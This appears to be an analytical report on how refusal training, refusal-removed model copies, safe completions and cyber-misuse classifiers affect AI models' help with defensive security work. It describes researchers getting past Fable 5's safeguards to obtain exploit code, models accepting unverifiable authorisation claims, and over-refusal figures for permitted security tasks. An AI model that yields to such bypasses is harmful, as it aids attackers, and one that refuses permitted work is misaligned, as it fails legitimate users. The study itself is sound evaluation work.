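The copy had a much larger advantage at repairing the code. The researchers took 59 vulnerabilities from Vul4J, a collection of real Java flaws with the projects and tests needed to check a fix. They asked for each patch in three wordings, for a total of 177 requests per version of Gemma. Software then looked for a patch in the answer, applied it to the project, compiled the result, and ran a test that triggers the vulnerability. A patch that blocked the trigger also had to pass the project's other tests.

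| Stage reached | Original Gemma | Refusal-removed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Usable patch | 53 (29.9%) | 120 (67.8%) |
| Patch applied | 44 (24.9%) | 115 (65.0%) |
| Project compiled | 16 (9.0%) | 58 (32.8%) |
| Vulnerability blocked | 3 (1.7%) | 12 (6.8%) |
| All tests passed | 2 (1.1%) | 6 (3.4%) |

The copy produced 120 usable patches, compared with the original's 53. Its patches also compiled more often (48 percent compared with 30 percent), but very few worked. Six of the copy's usable patches passed every test (5.0 percent), compared with two of the original's (3.8 percent). The copy's lead therefore comes mainly from producing more usable patches. That lead is only four patches, and if the two versions were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance more than one time in five.

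The copy rarely refuses, yet it gave no usable patch for 57 of the 177 requests, so something other than refusal, such as a formatting problem, must have caused many of those failures. The same problem could have affected the original.

### How wording changed the results

The original model's results depended heavily on the wording of the request. Given the same 59 vulnerabilities each time, it produced usable patches for 32 with neutral code-review wording, 13 when the request described an authorised security review, and 8 when the request used more explicit security terms.

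The copy produced usable patches for 40 of the 59 neutral requests and 80 of the 118 others, or 67.8 percent of each, while the original's rate dropped from 54 percent on neutral requests to 18 percent on the others. If the copy were simply better at Java or at formatting patches, its advantage should have been about the same under every wording. The widening gap is the best evidence in the comparison that behaviour linked to refusal interferes with legitimate repair work. It doesn't show that the original openly refused, because general advice without a patch would also count as unusable.

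With neutral wording alone, the original model produced more Java patches that passed every test, by two to one. The researchers then used neutral requests for repairs in Python and in C and C++. The final check differs somewhat between the three collections.

| Language | Vulnerabilities | Usable, original | Usable, copy | Passed final check, original | Passed final check, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
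| Java | 59 | 32 | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| Python | 71 | 68 | 61 | 6 | 5 |
| C and C++ | 65 | 62 | 54 | 7 | 4 |

In C and C++, the original did better than the copy at every stage the researchers could measure, with 15 final successes across the three collections to the copy's 10. The numbers are small, but based on them, a defender who words requests neutrally has no reason to prefer the copy.

The original Gemma also produced usable patches for 95 percent of the C and C++ flaws but only 54 percent of the Java ones, even though both sets of requests used neutral wording. The gap seems to come from something in the Java test unrelated to security, perhaps the required patch format.

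These wordings mix a claim of authorisation with security vocabulary, so the researchers ran another experiment that varied the two separately. They wrote each request with and without a clause about an internal security review, and used four levels of security vocabulary, from none to a dense version with two terms for attack tactics and two for types of vulnerability. The code, the output format and the scoring stayed the same.

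The effects in the controlled experiment were small. Gemma's copy was better at finding vulnerable lines at every level of security vocabulary, with and without the clause. In requests without the clause, its lead never exceeded 1.3 points. The original was better at naming CWE types when the wording was neutral, but each added level shifted the gap towards the copy by about 0.8 points on average. The experiment didn't include repair, where wording had mattered most, so it is unclear whether the claim of authorisation or the security vocabulary cut the original's usable patches from 32 to 13.

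Wording also changed the answers of the copy, which rarely refuses. When security terms replaced neutral wording, the original model named a different CWE type for 28 to 33 percent of the samples, and the copy did so for about 29 percent.

Such effects are common in security tests. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same programs with different instructions. One instruction was to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines, and another was to identify potential violations. With the second instruction, the models flagged vulnerable C and C++ programs more often, by an average of 19.6 percentage points, but they also flagged more of the safe programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's flagging rate rose by 16.9 points for vulnerable programs and 23.4 points for safe ones.

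The wording made the models more likely to flag code as vulnerable, but no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. A change in a model's verdict after rewording is therefore not good evidence of refusal training. The patch experiment is more informative because it includes a copy of the model that rarely refuses. That copy's output of usable patches held steady.

### Tests on security agents

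Part of Gemma's gap in the patch test might still come from something other than refusals, and an earlier experiment with the same original model makes this more likely. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) ran four models and their less restricted copies as agents that could read files, run tools and submit a report. The agents made five attempts at each of 30 small security tasks, such as locating a flaw or checking whether an attacker could reach it. As a control, they also attempted 12 ordinary programming tasks. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

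| Model | Security, original | Security, copy | Ordinary programming, original | Ordinary programming, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

David and Gervais found no refusals in any of the Gemma 4 31B security runs, so refusals don't explain why the original model did worse on security than the copy without refusal behaviour. In one failed run, the original opened the right file and wrote a plausible report but blamed the wrong function, while the copy named the correct one.

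The gap was even larger in ordinary programming, which gives a model little reason to refuse. David and Gervais had planned to attribute a gap in security work to safety tuning only if ordinary programming showed no comparable gap, and the Gemma results do not meet that condition. A recent model of this size should be able to fix some simple bugs, so the original model's failure in all 60 runs suggests that it had trouble with the test setup.

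Another experiment supports this. When the software accepted only tool commands in exactly the right format, the original Gemma 4 31B failed at tool use in all 50 runs, and the copy failed in only one. A similar weakness could have reduced the number of usable Java patches the original produced, but it would not explain why that number fell so sharply when the wording changed.

The other two copies did worse than their originals, though Qwen2.5-Coder's drop was small enough to be due to chance. Llama's copy was much worse at following the format for tool commands, and tool failures ended 124 of its 150 security runs. No version of Gemma succeeded at the hardest tasks, which were to show that a flaw could be triggered and to verify that a patch blocked it.

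Zabihi and Pelaseyed tested newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, on two established benchmarks. In CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. In CyberGym, it has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one.

| Model | Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by original | Solved by copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
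| DeepSeek | CVE-Bench | 78 | 17 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | CyberGym | 120 | 17 | 19 |
| GLM | CVE-Bench | 78 | 23 | 23 |
| GLM | CyberGym | 120 | 22 | 36 |

Only the difference for GLM on CyberGym is statistically significant, and it would not be if one task's result changed. That difference reversed when Zabihi and Pelaseyed looked at results from commercial services that ran GLM and a refusal-removed version on the same 120 tasks, where the original solved 69 and the altered version 56. The services used different testing software and possibly a different altered copy, so their results don't refute the first ones, but the altered version's advantage isn't dependable.

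Zabihi and Pelaseyed also checked whether refusals had caused the original models' failures. In 41 cases across their own tests, the copy succeeded where the original failed. Excerpts from the originals' runs in these cases showed no refusals. Most of those runs reached the step limit or ended without a recorded finish. The excerpts left out much of the text, so they could have missed some refusals.

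Telling the agents that the work was an authorised defensive test in an isolated environment had no clear effect either. On CVE-Bench, the original DeepSeek solved 17 tasks without this statement and 24 with it, a difference that could be chance, while both versions of GLM went from 23 to 21. In David and Gervais's experiment, the original Gemma 4 31B had one success without a similar statement and none in 150 runs with it.

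### What else the alteration may change

A refusal-removed copy is a useful comparison only to the extent that it otherwise matches the original. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* ("abliteration" is a common name for removing refusals), tested this on a task that gives a model no reason to refuse. Smaller models from the Gemma and Qwen families read reports on 60 Polish companies and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next week. None of the models refused, but both altered copies predicted a rise more often than their originals, by 12.2 points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. The Gemma copy was also slightly less confident in its predictions than its original, while the Qwen copy was more confident.

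If removing refusals changes a model's judgement of share prices, it could also change how readily the model calls code vulnerable. That could explain small differences in flaw detection even when neither version refuses.

Removing refusals seems to affect general ability to varying degrees. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* reports that it changed the scores of six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters by at most 2.1 points on a general-knowledge test. But in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), reasoning models altered in this way generally did worse on difficult maths and science questions. An altered copy might therefore refuse less but also reason less well, and its final score would not show the two changes separately.

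Differences in how the two versions are packaged and run can also produce false findings. In an early trial, Fafuła compared an original with a copy that had been compressed differently, and the copy seemed to express less doubt. With uncompressed versions, the Gemma copy instead stated lower confidence than the original. Another copy later turned out to include an outdated template, the file that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. The template garbled the instructions, so Fafuła discarded the results and reran that part of the experiment.

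The July 2026 comparison used the same compressed format and software for both versions of Gemma, but it used the altered copy as its maker had released it. A hidden difference in packaging could therefore account for some of the gap in usable patches between the two versions. It is less likely to explain the original's drop from 32 usable patches to 8, because both figures come from the same version.

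## Safe completions and high-level-only answers

When the original Gemma failed to produce a usable Java patch, it may have refused or given general advice without a patch. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, is the best-documented way to train a model to give general answers on purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes it in detail.

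### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model to decide from the request alone whether to answer in full or not at all. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI show the weakness of this approach with two requests about igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. In both, the user asks for the same current, battery type, wire length and misfire probability. OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training, gave full figures when the request read like an engineering problem but refused when the request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". An attacker could therefore get the figures by rewording the request, and an honest user could be refused because of how they worded theirs.

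GPT-5 did not give the figures even for the engineering version. It pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit model with symbols in place of numbers. This answer is safer if the user is building a bomb, but o3's would have helped a firework technician more.

OpenAI changed its policy as well as its training. Under the old policy on illicit behaviour, the test was whether a request resembled a search for instructions. The test is now whether an answer would make harmful action materially easier, for example through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. Intent matters only when a user openly states a harmful aim. The model should then refuse, even if the information itself would be allowed.

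*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work on safe answers that give reasons and suggest alternatives. Its own method makes refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses, so a defender would get a better explanation but no more of the withheld material.

### The two training stages

Safe-completion training begins with supervised fine-tuning:

1. The researchers attach the relevant safety policy to a request and tell a reasoning model to consult it.
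2. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. It can answer in full, give only high-level guidance, or refuse with a brief reason and some alternatives.
3. Another model, which also has the policy, removes examples with unsafe answers.
4. The researchers train on the original request without the policy text, so the model has to learn to recall the policy itself.

Reinforcement learning follows. Two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and

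*reward = helpfulness × safety.*

An answer that fully complies with the policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and minor violations fall in between. An answer can earn its helpfulness score directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by offering relevant alternatives and explaining a refusal well.

Suppose a defender asks for a working exploit, and the reward models give these scores to three possible answers:

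| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Tool that finds vulnerable systems | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Working exploit | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Training would favour the tool over the exploit unless the exploit's safety score rose above 0.6. If the policy counts the exploit as a severe violation, its reward is zero however much the defender needs it. A flat refusal receives almost no reward here, whereas PurpCode gave a reward of 0.8 for refusing a secure-coding task.

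The reward uses only one helpfulness score, so it doesn't distinguish a finished task from a good alternative. The model can receive 0.6 without doing any of what the defender asked. If the reward model overrates alternatives, the model will learn to offer them even where they are useless.

### Results against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, using the same amount of safety training but different methods. This controlled comparison could also show whether the method affects coding skill, but they report only safety and helpfulness. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, although those models differ in many other ways.

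The test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. A language model sorted the requests into benign, dual-use and malicious, judged whether each answer was safe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer. It raised helpfulness by more than a point on malicious requests, but only slightly on dual-use ones, which matter most to defenders. However, the sorting was rough and leaned towards "malicious", and Yuan and colleagues give "exploit this buffer overflow" as an example of a request whose intent is a matter of opinion. Some of the requests with the large gain may therefore have been legitimate security work.

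GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and by 10 on malicious ones, and its safe answers were also more helpful.

Leaving unsafe answers out of these helpfulness averages can hide a loss of helpfulness. Suppose an older model answers five of ten dual-use requests in full and refuses the rest, and the grader calls three of the full answers unsafe. The two remaining full answers score 4 and the five refusals score 1, for an average of 1.9. A newer model gives the same two full answers but only general safety advice, which scores 2, for the other eight. It averages 2.4, so it looks more helpful. If the three unsafe answers had been included at 4 points each, the older model would have averaged 2.5. Three users no longer get complete answers, and even if all three were defenders, the results would count that change only as an improvement in safety.

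A comparison by human reviewers avoids this problem because it includes every answer. For 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Models compared | Safe, refusal training (%) | Safe, safe completions (%) | More helpful, refusal training (%) | More helpful, safe completions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87 | 90 | 30 | 53 |
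| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85 | 90 | 32 | 56 |

The rest of the helpfulness comparisons were ties. These results are good evidence that people generally prefer safe completions. But OpenAI chose the reviewers for their record on general knowledge work, and the reviewers judged which answer was more helpful, not whether either was enough to finish a job.

Yuan and colleagues give no separate results for cybersecurity. They include it in the illicit category, which makes up 67 percent of the requests and also covers biological weapons and general wrongdoing. In their one case study, on 620 biology prompts, safe-completion training raised the controlled model's helpfulness by about half a point without making it less safe. When GPT-5 Thinking gave an unsafe answer, the potential harm was moderate or high 14.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.7 percent for o3. The gain in helpfulness may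 not carry over to security work, because a security tester often needs code that runs, while a biology student may be satisfied with an overview.

### What later system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests and safeguards, attributes the fast version of GPT-5's safer handling of illicit requests, compared with GPT-4o, to safe completions, though the comparison doesn't isolate the method's effect. OpenAI had also trained codex-1, an earlier coding agent, on malware scenarios, where some requests called for "only contextual or defensive content".

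OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, contains the clearest acknowledgement of a drawback. It reports a small drop in helpfulness on high-risk dual-use security requests and a minimal drop on benign requests, but gives no figures for either.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model complies fully with low-risk dual-use requests and gives safe completions for high-risk ones, including complex exploitation techniques and large-scale scanning. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI writes that it trained the model to complete dual-use requests and to hold back on unauthorised destructive actions against other people's systems. It's therefore unclear which kind of answer a penetration tester should expect.

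OpenAI added training to reduce unnecessary refusals and excessive caveats in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The model's published security scores, 0.978 on requests from real users and 0.987 on synthetic ones, measure only whether answers were "not unsafe", so a model that refused everything would score a perfect 1. The main score in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the "safe completion rate", also measures only whether responses avoid being disallowed, and a flat refusal counts as a safe completion. OpenAI measures over-refusal separately and found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats.

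The cards also show how partial answers can make a model seem less capable. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave safe completions 30 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI says this explains the apparent dip in GPT-5.2 Thinking's score. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65.0 percent on the test, but 83.8 percent when OpenAI counted refusals, safe completions and cheating as correct. The higher score is accurate only if the model knew every answer it withheld, so its real ability probably lies between the two scores. Safe completions could also lower scores on security tests.

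### What GPT-5.5 offers in place of an exploit

In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for a proof of concept with an exploit, plus documentation, for CVE-2025-55182. This published flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites, lets an attacker run commands on the server. OpenAI presents the task as defensive work to check that a fix works in an authorised environment, although the request doesn't mention that purpose.

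With the default safeguards, OpenAI may flag the chat as a possible security risk. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 declines to write the exploit and offers "a safe defensive PoC instead". The options include a scanner that checks software versions, rules for finding attacks in logs, and notes on which versions are affected and how to fix them. The user has to reply to get any of these.

Suppose the hospital's security engineer has just heard about the flaw and doesn't know which of the hospital's web applications use the affected software. The scanner would find them, the log rules might reveal an earlier attack, and the notes would help whoever installs the update, so an exploit would add little.

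A week later, the engineer has installed the update and wants to know whether it worked. The scanner can confirm the new version number, but a server that nobody restarted may still be running the old code. If another team blocked the attack with a firewall rule instead of updating, the version number doesn't show whether the rule works. The direct test is to run an exploit against an unpatched copy, see it succeed, and then run it against the patched system. Without the first run, a failure on the patched system might only mean that the exploit was broken. Nothing GPT-5.5 offers can perform this test, and even the log rules can't be checked without something that imitates an attack.

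OpenAI accepts that defenders need exploits. Its GPT-5.2-Codex addendum lists adapting exploits among the techniques that are "essential for patch validation". The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that validated proof-of-concept exploits could meaningfully speed up defenders' work, but OpenAI reserves the capability for verified users. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit when an approved user sends the same request, so the default answer isn't due to a lack of ability.

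### How to measure partial help

A refusal count records each response as either a refusal or an answer. GPT-5.5 declines the task and then offers something else, so graders might disagree about which to record. Counting the response as a refusal hides the help that the engineer got in the first week, while counting it as an answer hides the failure in the second. A response that just recommends general precautions, without declining anything, would probably pass as help.

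Graded rubrics can record more detail. On Yuan and colleagues' scale, a 1 means no value, such as a flat refusal; a 2 means only safety education or general guidance; a 3 means part of the task or concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal; and a 4 means a full and detailed answer. GPT-5.5's offer might deserve a 3 for the engineer looking for vulnerable applications but a 2 or less for the engineer testing the patch. The same text can get different scores because the score depends on the user's goal, which the grader has to guess if the request doesn't state it.

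Researchers could solve this by writing down each user's goal, and what a sufficient answer must contain, before they grade any answers. Publishing the share of answers at each score would also help, because an average of 2.5 could mean either that everyone got partial help or that half the users got everything and half got nothing.

When a task produces code, researchers can test whether the code works. A proof of concept for checking a patch would pass if it triggered the flaw in the old version and not in the new one. General advice would fail, however sensible it sounded. The Java repair test on Gemma worked this way. Such a test should continue past the first reply. Otherwise, it will count a model's offer to provide a scanner as a failure, even though the user could have got the scanner by accepting.

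Task completion rates show a far larger loss than the safety scores do. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with default access, compared with 92 percent for users with approved access. The 92 percent rate shows that Astra can usually write these exploits. But the 2.4 percent rate doesn't show how many of the failures were flat refusals, partial answers or blocks by a filter. A researcher would have to read the answers to find out.

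### The case for withholding detail

A safe completion leaves defenders no worse off than a flat refusal would, and many will find the scanner or the notes useful. Defenders lose something only if the older model would have answered in full, as o3 did with the pyrogen question.

The withheld detail is also what an attacker needs most. In CyberDualEval, the proofs of concept that experts rated closest to an attack made full exploits much easier to build. A list of the hospital's own outdated software is far less useful to an outsider. Judging the answer, like the content-based approach of Linder and colleagues, makes it harder for attackers to succeed by posing as defenders. Withholding the detail achieves less if a working exploit for the same flaw is already public.

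Not every proof of concept carries this risk, and the lowest-rated ones in CyberDualEval led to no full exploits. A program that only crashes a test server could be enough to check some patches, and a policy could allow it as a safe completion. CVE-2025-55182 is a harder case because the flaw lets an attacker run commands. A harmless demonstration might run a command that prints the date, and an attacker would only have to swap in a different command.

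## Developers' own tests and deployed cyber filters

When a closed model doesn't help an outside researcher with a security request, the researcher often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the response. A developer can switch the filter off and test the model alone. Anthropic reports such tests in its system cards, so its figures show how willing a leading model is to do security work after safety training.

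### The Claude Code test

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can read files and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic tests how a model handles security requests there with 122 prompts. Of these, 61 break the company's usage policy, for example by asking for malware or for software that monitors someone without their consent. The other 61 are sensitive but permitted, such as requests to run network reconnaissance tools, test a website for vulnerabilities or analyse the output of a penetration test. The model gets each prompt ten times, with Claude Code's usual tools and system prompt but without the classifiers that may screen customers' requests.

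The table combines results from the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different filters. Fable is for the general public and Mythos is for vetted users. The last column shows refusal quality, calculated with CyberDualEval's formula, where 1 is a perfect score.

| System card | Model | Malicious requests refused (%) | Permitted requests helped with (%) | Combined score |
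|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6 | 97.3 | 0.74 |
| Sonnet 5 | Mythos Preview | 96.2 | 89.2 | 0.85 |
| Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 0.90 |
| Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | 90.3 | 99.6 | 0.90 |
| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 0.84 |
| Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5 | 90.7 | 99.0 | 0.90 |
| Fable 5.1 | Sonnet 5 | 90.7 | 96.9 | 0.88 |
| Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | 83.6 | 99.7 | 0.83 |
| Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 0.89 |

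Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more permitted ones. Out of 610 attempts of each kind, malicious requests that the model failed to refuse fell from about 143 to about 47, while permitted requests that it failed to help with rose from about 16 to about 52. The combined score improved, but it weights both errors equally, and most programmers send far more permitted requests than malicious ones.

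The increase in over-refusal is also less certain than the improvement in refusing malicious requests. Ten runs of the same prompt tend to give the same result, and a single prompt that the model always refuses changes the score by 1.6 points. Three or four such prompts could account for the whole drop in the score on permitted requests, while it would take about ten to account for the gain on malicious requests.

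Changes to the test itself had almost as large an effect. Sonnet 5 helped with 91.6 percent of permitted requests according to its own card, but 96.9 percent according to the Fable 5.1 card. Anthropic attributes the difference to updates to the evaluation, so scores are comparable only within a single card.

Models have not become steadily more cautious. Mythos Preview refused malicious requests at the highest rate in its card's table and helped with permitted ones at the lowest, while Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests in the later table and helped with the most permitted ones. Mythos 5 refused about 90 percent of the malicious requests and still helped with at least 99 percent of the permitted ones, so a model can refuse most harmful requests of this kind without refusing much legitimate work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model helped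 with permitted security tasks at the highest rate of any model in its comparison, but refused malicious ones at the lowest.

That result looks very different from Opus 5.5's many refusals in CyberDualEval. CyberDualEval's tasks were more demanding, but almost all of the closed models' refusals also came from the provider's service rather than the model. The model by itself probably refuses much less often than customers would guess.

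Newer Claude models also seem to respond differently to claims of permission. In tests on election-related requests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was sometimes more receptive than Sonnet 4.6 when a user described a request as authorised red-teaming (a simulated attack to test defences). Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Anthropic reports this as a possible weakness, alongside cooperation with misuse, although it would help an honest penetration tester.

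OpenAI's main safety scores don't fit into the table because they count flat refusals as successes. Anthropic's paired figures are also limited, because they measure whether the model assists but don't assess the quality of its code or analysis.

### How the filters work

Anthropic's filter for Fable 5.1 has two stages. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the numbers the model computes as it processes text, screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the results from both stages determine whether to block. Anthropic trained this classifier on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

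On most of Anthropic's products, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers when a request is blocked. This greatly reduces performance on exploit work. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, which ran without some of the browser's usual protections. Fable 5.1 is the same model, but its classifiers fired consistently across all the capability tests, so Anthropic considers its performance on cyber tasks nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. A researcher who tested only Fable might wrongly conclude that safety training had made the model much less skilled.

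The filter can also react to text that the user didn't write. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. So a programmer asking for help with a harmless function could trigger a block because of something else in the project. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, and it may switch again if the original request is still in the conversation. Programs that use Fable through Anthropic's API get no replacement answer unless their developers have set one up.

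### Four categories of cyber use

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, and the classifiers are meant to treat each one differently. The table shows the intended treatment for Fable 5.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, evading antivirus software, improving or debugging malware, sabotaging power or water systems | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, developing exploits, gaining higher privileges on a system, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
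| Low-risk dual use | scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, reverse-engineering malware | allow, though some blocks will happen by mistake |

The prohibited category includes some techniques that Anthropic acknowledges defenders regularly use, such as evading detection. Anthropic blocks them because they are much more useful to attackers than to defenders and often appear in real attacks.

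Anthropic wants Fable to find and fix vulnerabilities that many other models could also find, but wants to block searches for those that only Fable could find. When someone asks a model to look for flaws in a large program, neither the person nor a filter reading the request can predict how obscure the flaws will be. This makes some wrongful blocks hard to avoid, even with a very good classifier.

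### Why Anthropic blocks requests that are probably benign

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two main reasons for the safety margin. Classifiers make mistakes, so a strict cutoff lets fewer harmful requests through by accident. Also, someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only the low-risk requests inside the margin, not the dangerous ones behind it.

The cost comes from how rare harmful requests are. Suppose that 0.1 percent of a million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 99 percent of those but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It blocks 990 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 benign ones, so

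*benign share of blocks = 9,990 / (9,990 + 990) ≈ 91 percent.*

This can happen even though the filter is right about 99 percent of the time. Screening for cyber-related traffic first greatly reduces the number of benign requests blocked. Suppose that 50,000 of the million requests concern security, including all the harmful ones, and that the filter blocks nothing else. If it still flags 1 percent of the benign requests it examines, it blocks only 490 of them. A wide safety margin undoes most of that gain. The last row of the table assumes that the filter flags 20 percent of benign security requests in order to catch 99.9 percent of harmful ones. All these figures are invented.

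| Filter | Harmful requests blocked | Benign requests blocked | Benign share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines everything | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Examines security requests, narrow margin | 990 | 490 | 33% |
| Examines security requests, wide margin | 999 | 9,800 | 91% |

Widening the margin blocks nine more harmful requests and 9,310 more benign ones. The small gain in harmful requests blocked matters because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting past the narrow filter at least once, and about a 10 percent chance with the wide one. Whether that reduction justifies blocking thousands of ordinary requests depends on how much damage a single success could do.

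The example also shows why users disagree so much about these filters. With a wide margin, the filter blocks one in five legitimate security requests, so a security engineer would run into it often, while someone who writes only accounting software might never notice it.

### The launch and redeployment of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. It describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than it had used in any earlier launch. It expected the extra blocks to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities to the public.

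At launch, Fortune (2026) reported that Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management at Anthropic, acknowledged that the filter would block some benign requests at first and said the company was working on improvements. The strict filter made misuse harder. According to SC Media, Anthropic's automated attacks on the safeguards succeeded 5.4 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 percent of the time against Opus 4.8. Anthropic said most tasks in that test were simple and unlike real cyber operations.

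Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

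Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was only "routine defensive cybersecurity work" that had fallen inside the safety margin. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested.

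Although Anthropic says weaker models already do the same thing, it worked closely with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the behaviour. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says it also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often, so it is hard to judge whether the change was worthwhile.

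Such blocks can also distort tests of the model's ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, argues that Anthropic's safeguards make it impossible to measure Fable 5's abilities directly. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18 percent, second among the models tested, but it fell to 55.56 percent and 94th place when the testers counted refusals as failures. The drop shows how far a filter can lower a score, though cyber filters probably had little to do with it, since Fable also has filters for biology.

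The effect was smaller on Agents' Last Exam, an agent test. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks that the safeguards redirected to Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0 percent, which implies that the safeguards redirected about 15 percent of the tasks. The redirected tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the difference between the two rates isn't an exact measure of the filter's effect.

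### Changes since the redeployment

Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches users, because Anthropic considers these searches more common among attackers, who often don't have the source code. A hospital's security engineer can therefore use Fable to look for flaws in the source code of the hospital's own web application, but not in a purchased medical device whose maker keeps the code private.

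Malware reverse engineering may be a difficult case for this rule. Anthropic classes it as benign, but analysts usually have only the compiled program, and much of the work is the same whether they are looking for malicious behaviour or an exploitable flaw.

To measure wrongful blocks, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these coding tasks than Fable 5's, but more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. This is better evidence than invented prompts because the requests came from real users. But Anthropic's policy determined what counted as defensive, so a penetration tester's blocked request wouldn't be counted as an error.

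Sonnet 5's lighter filter had a drawback too, missing some of the prohibited searches for flaws in compiled programs. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught everything in a broader test of harmful requests, which suggests that the test is now too easy to show how much a narrower margin would reduce protection.

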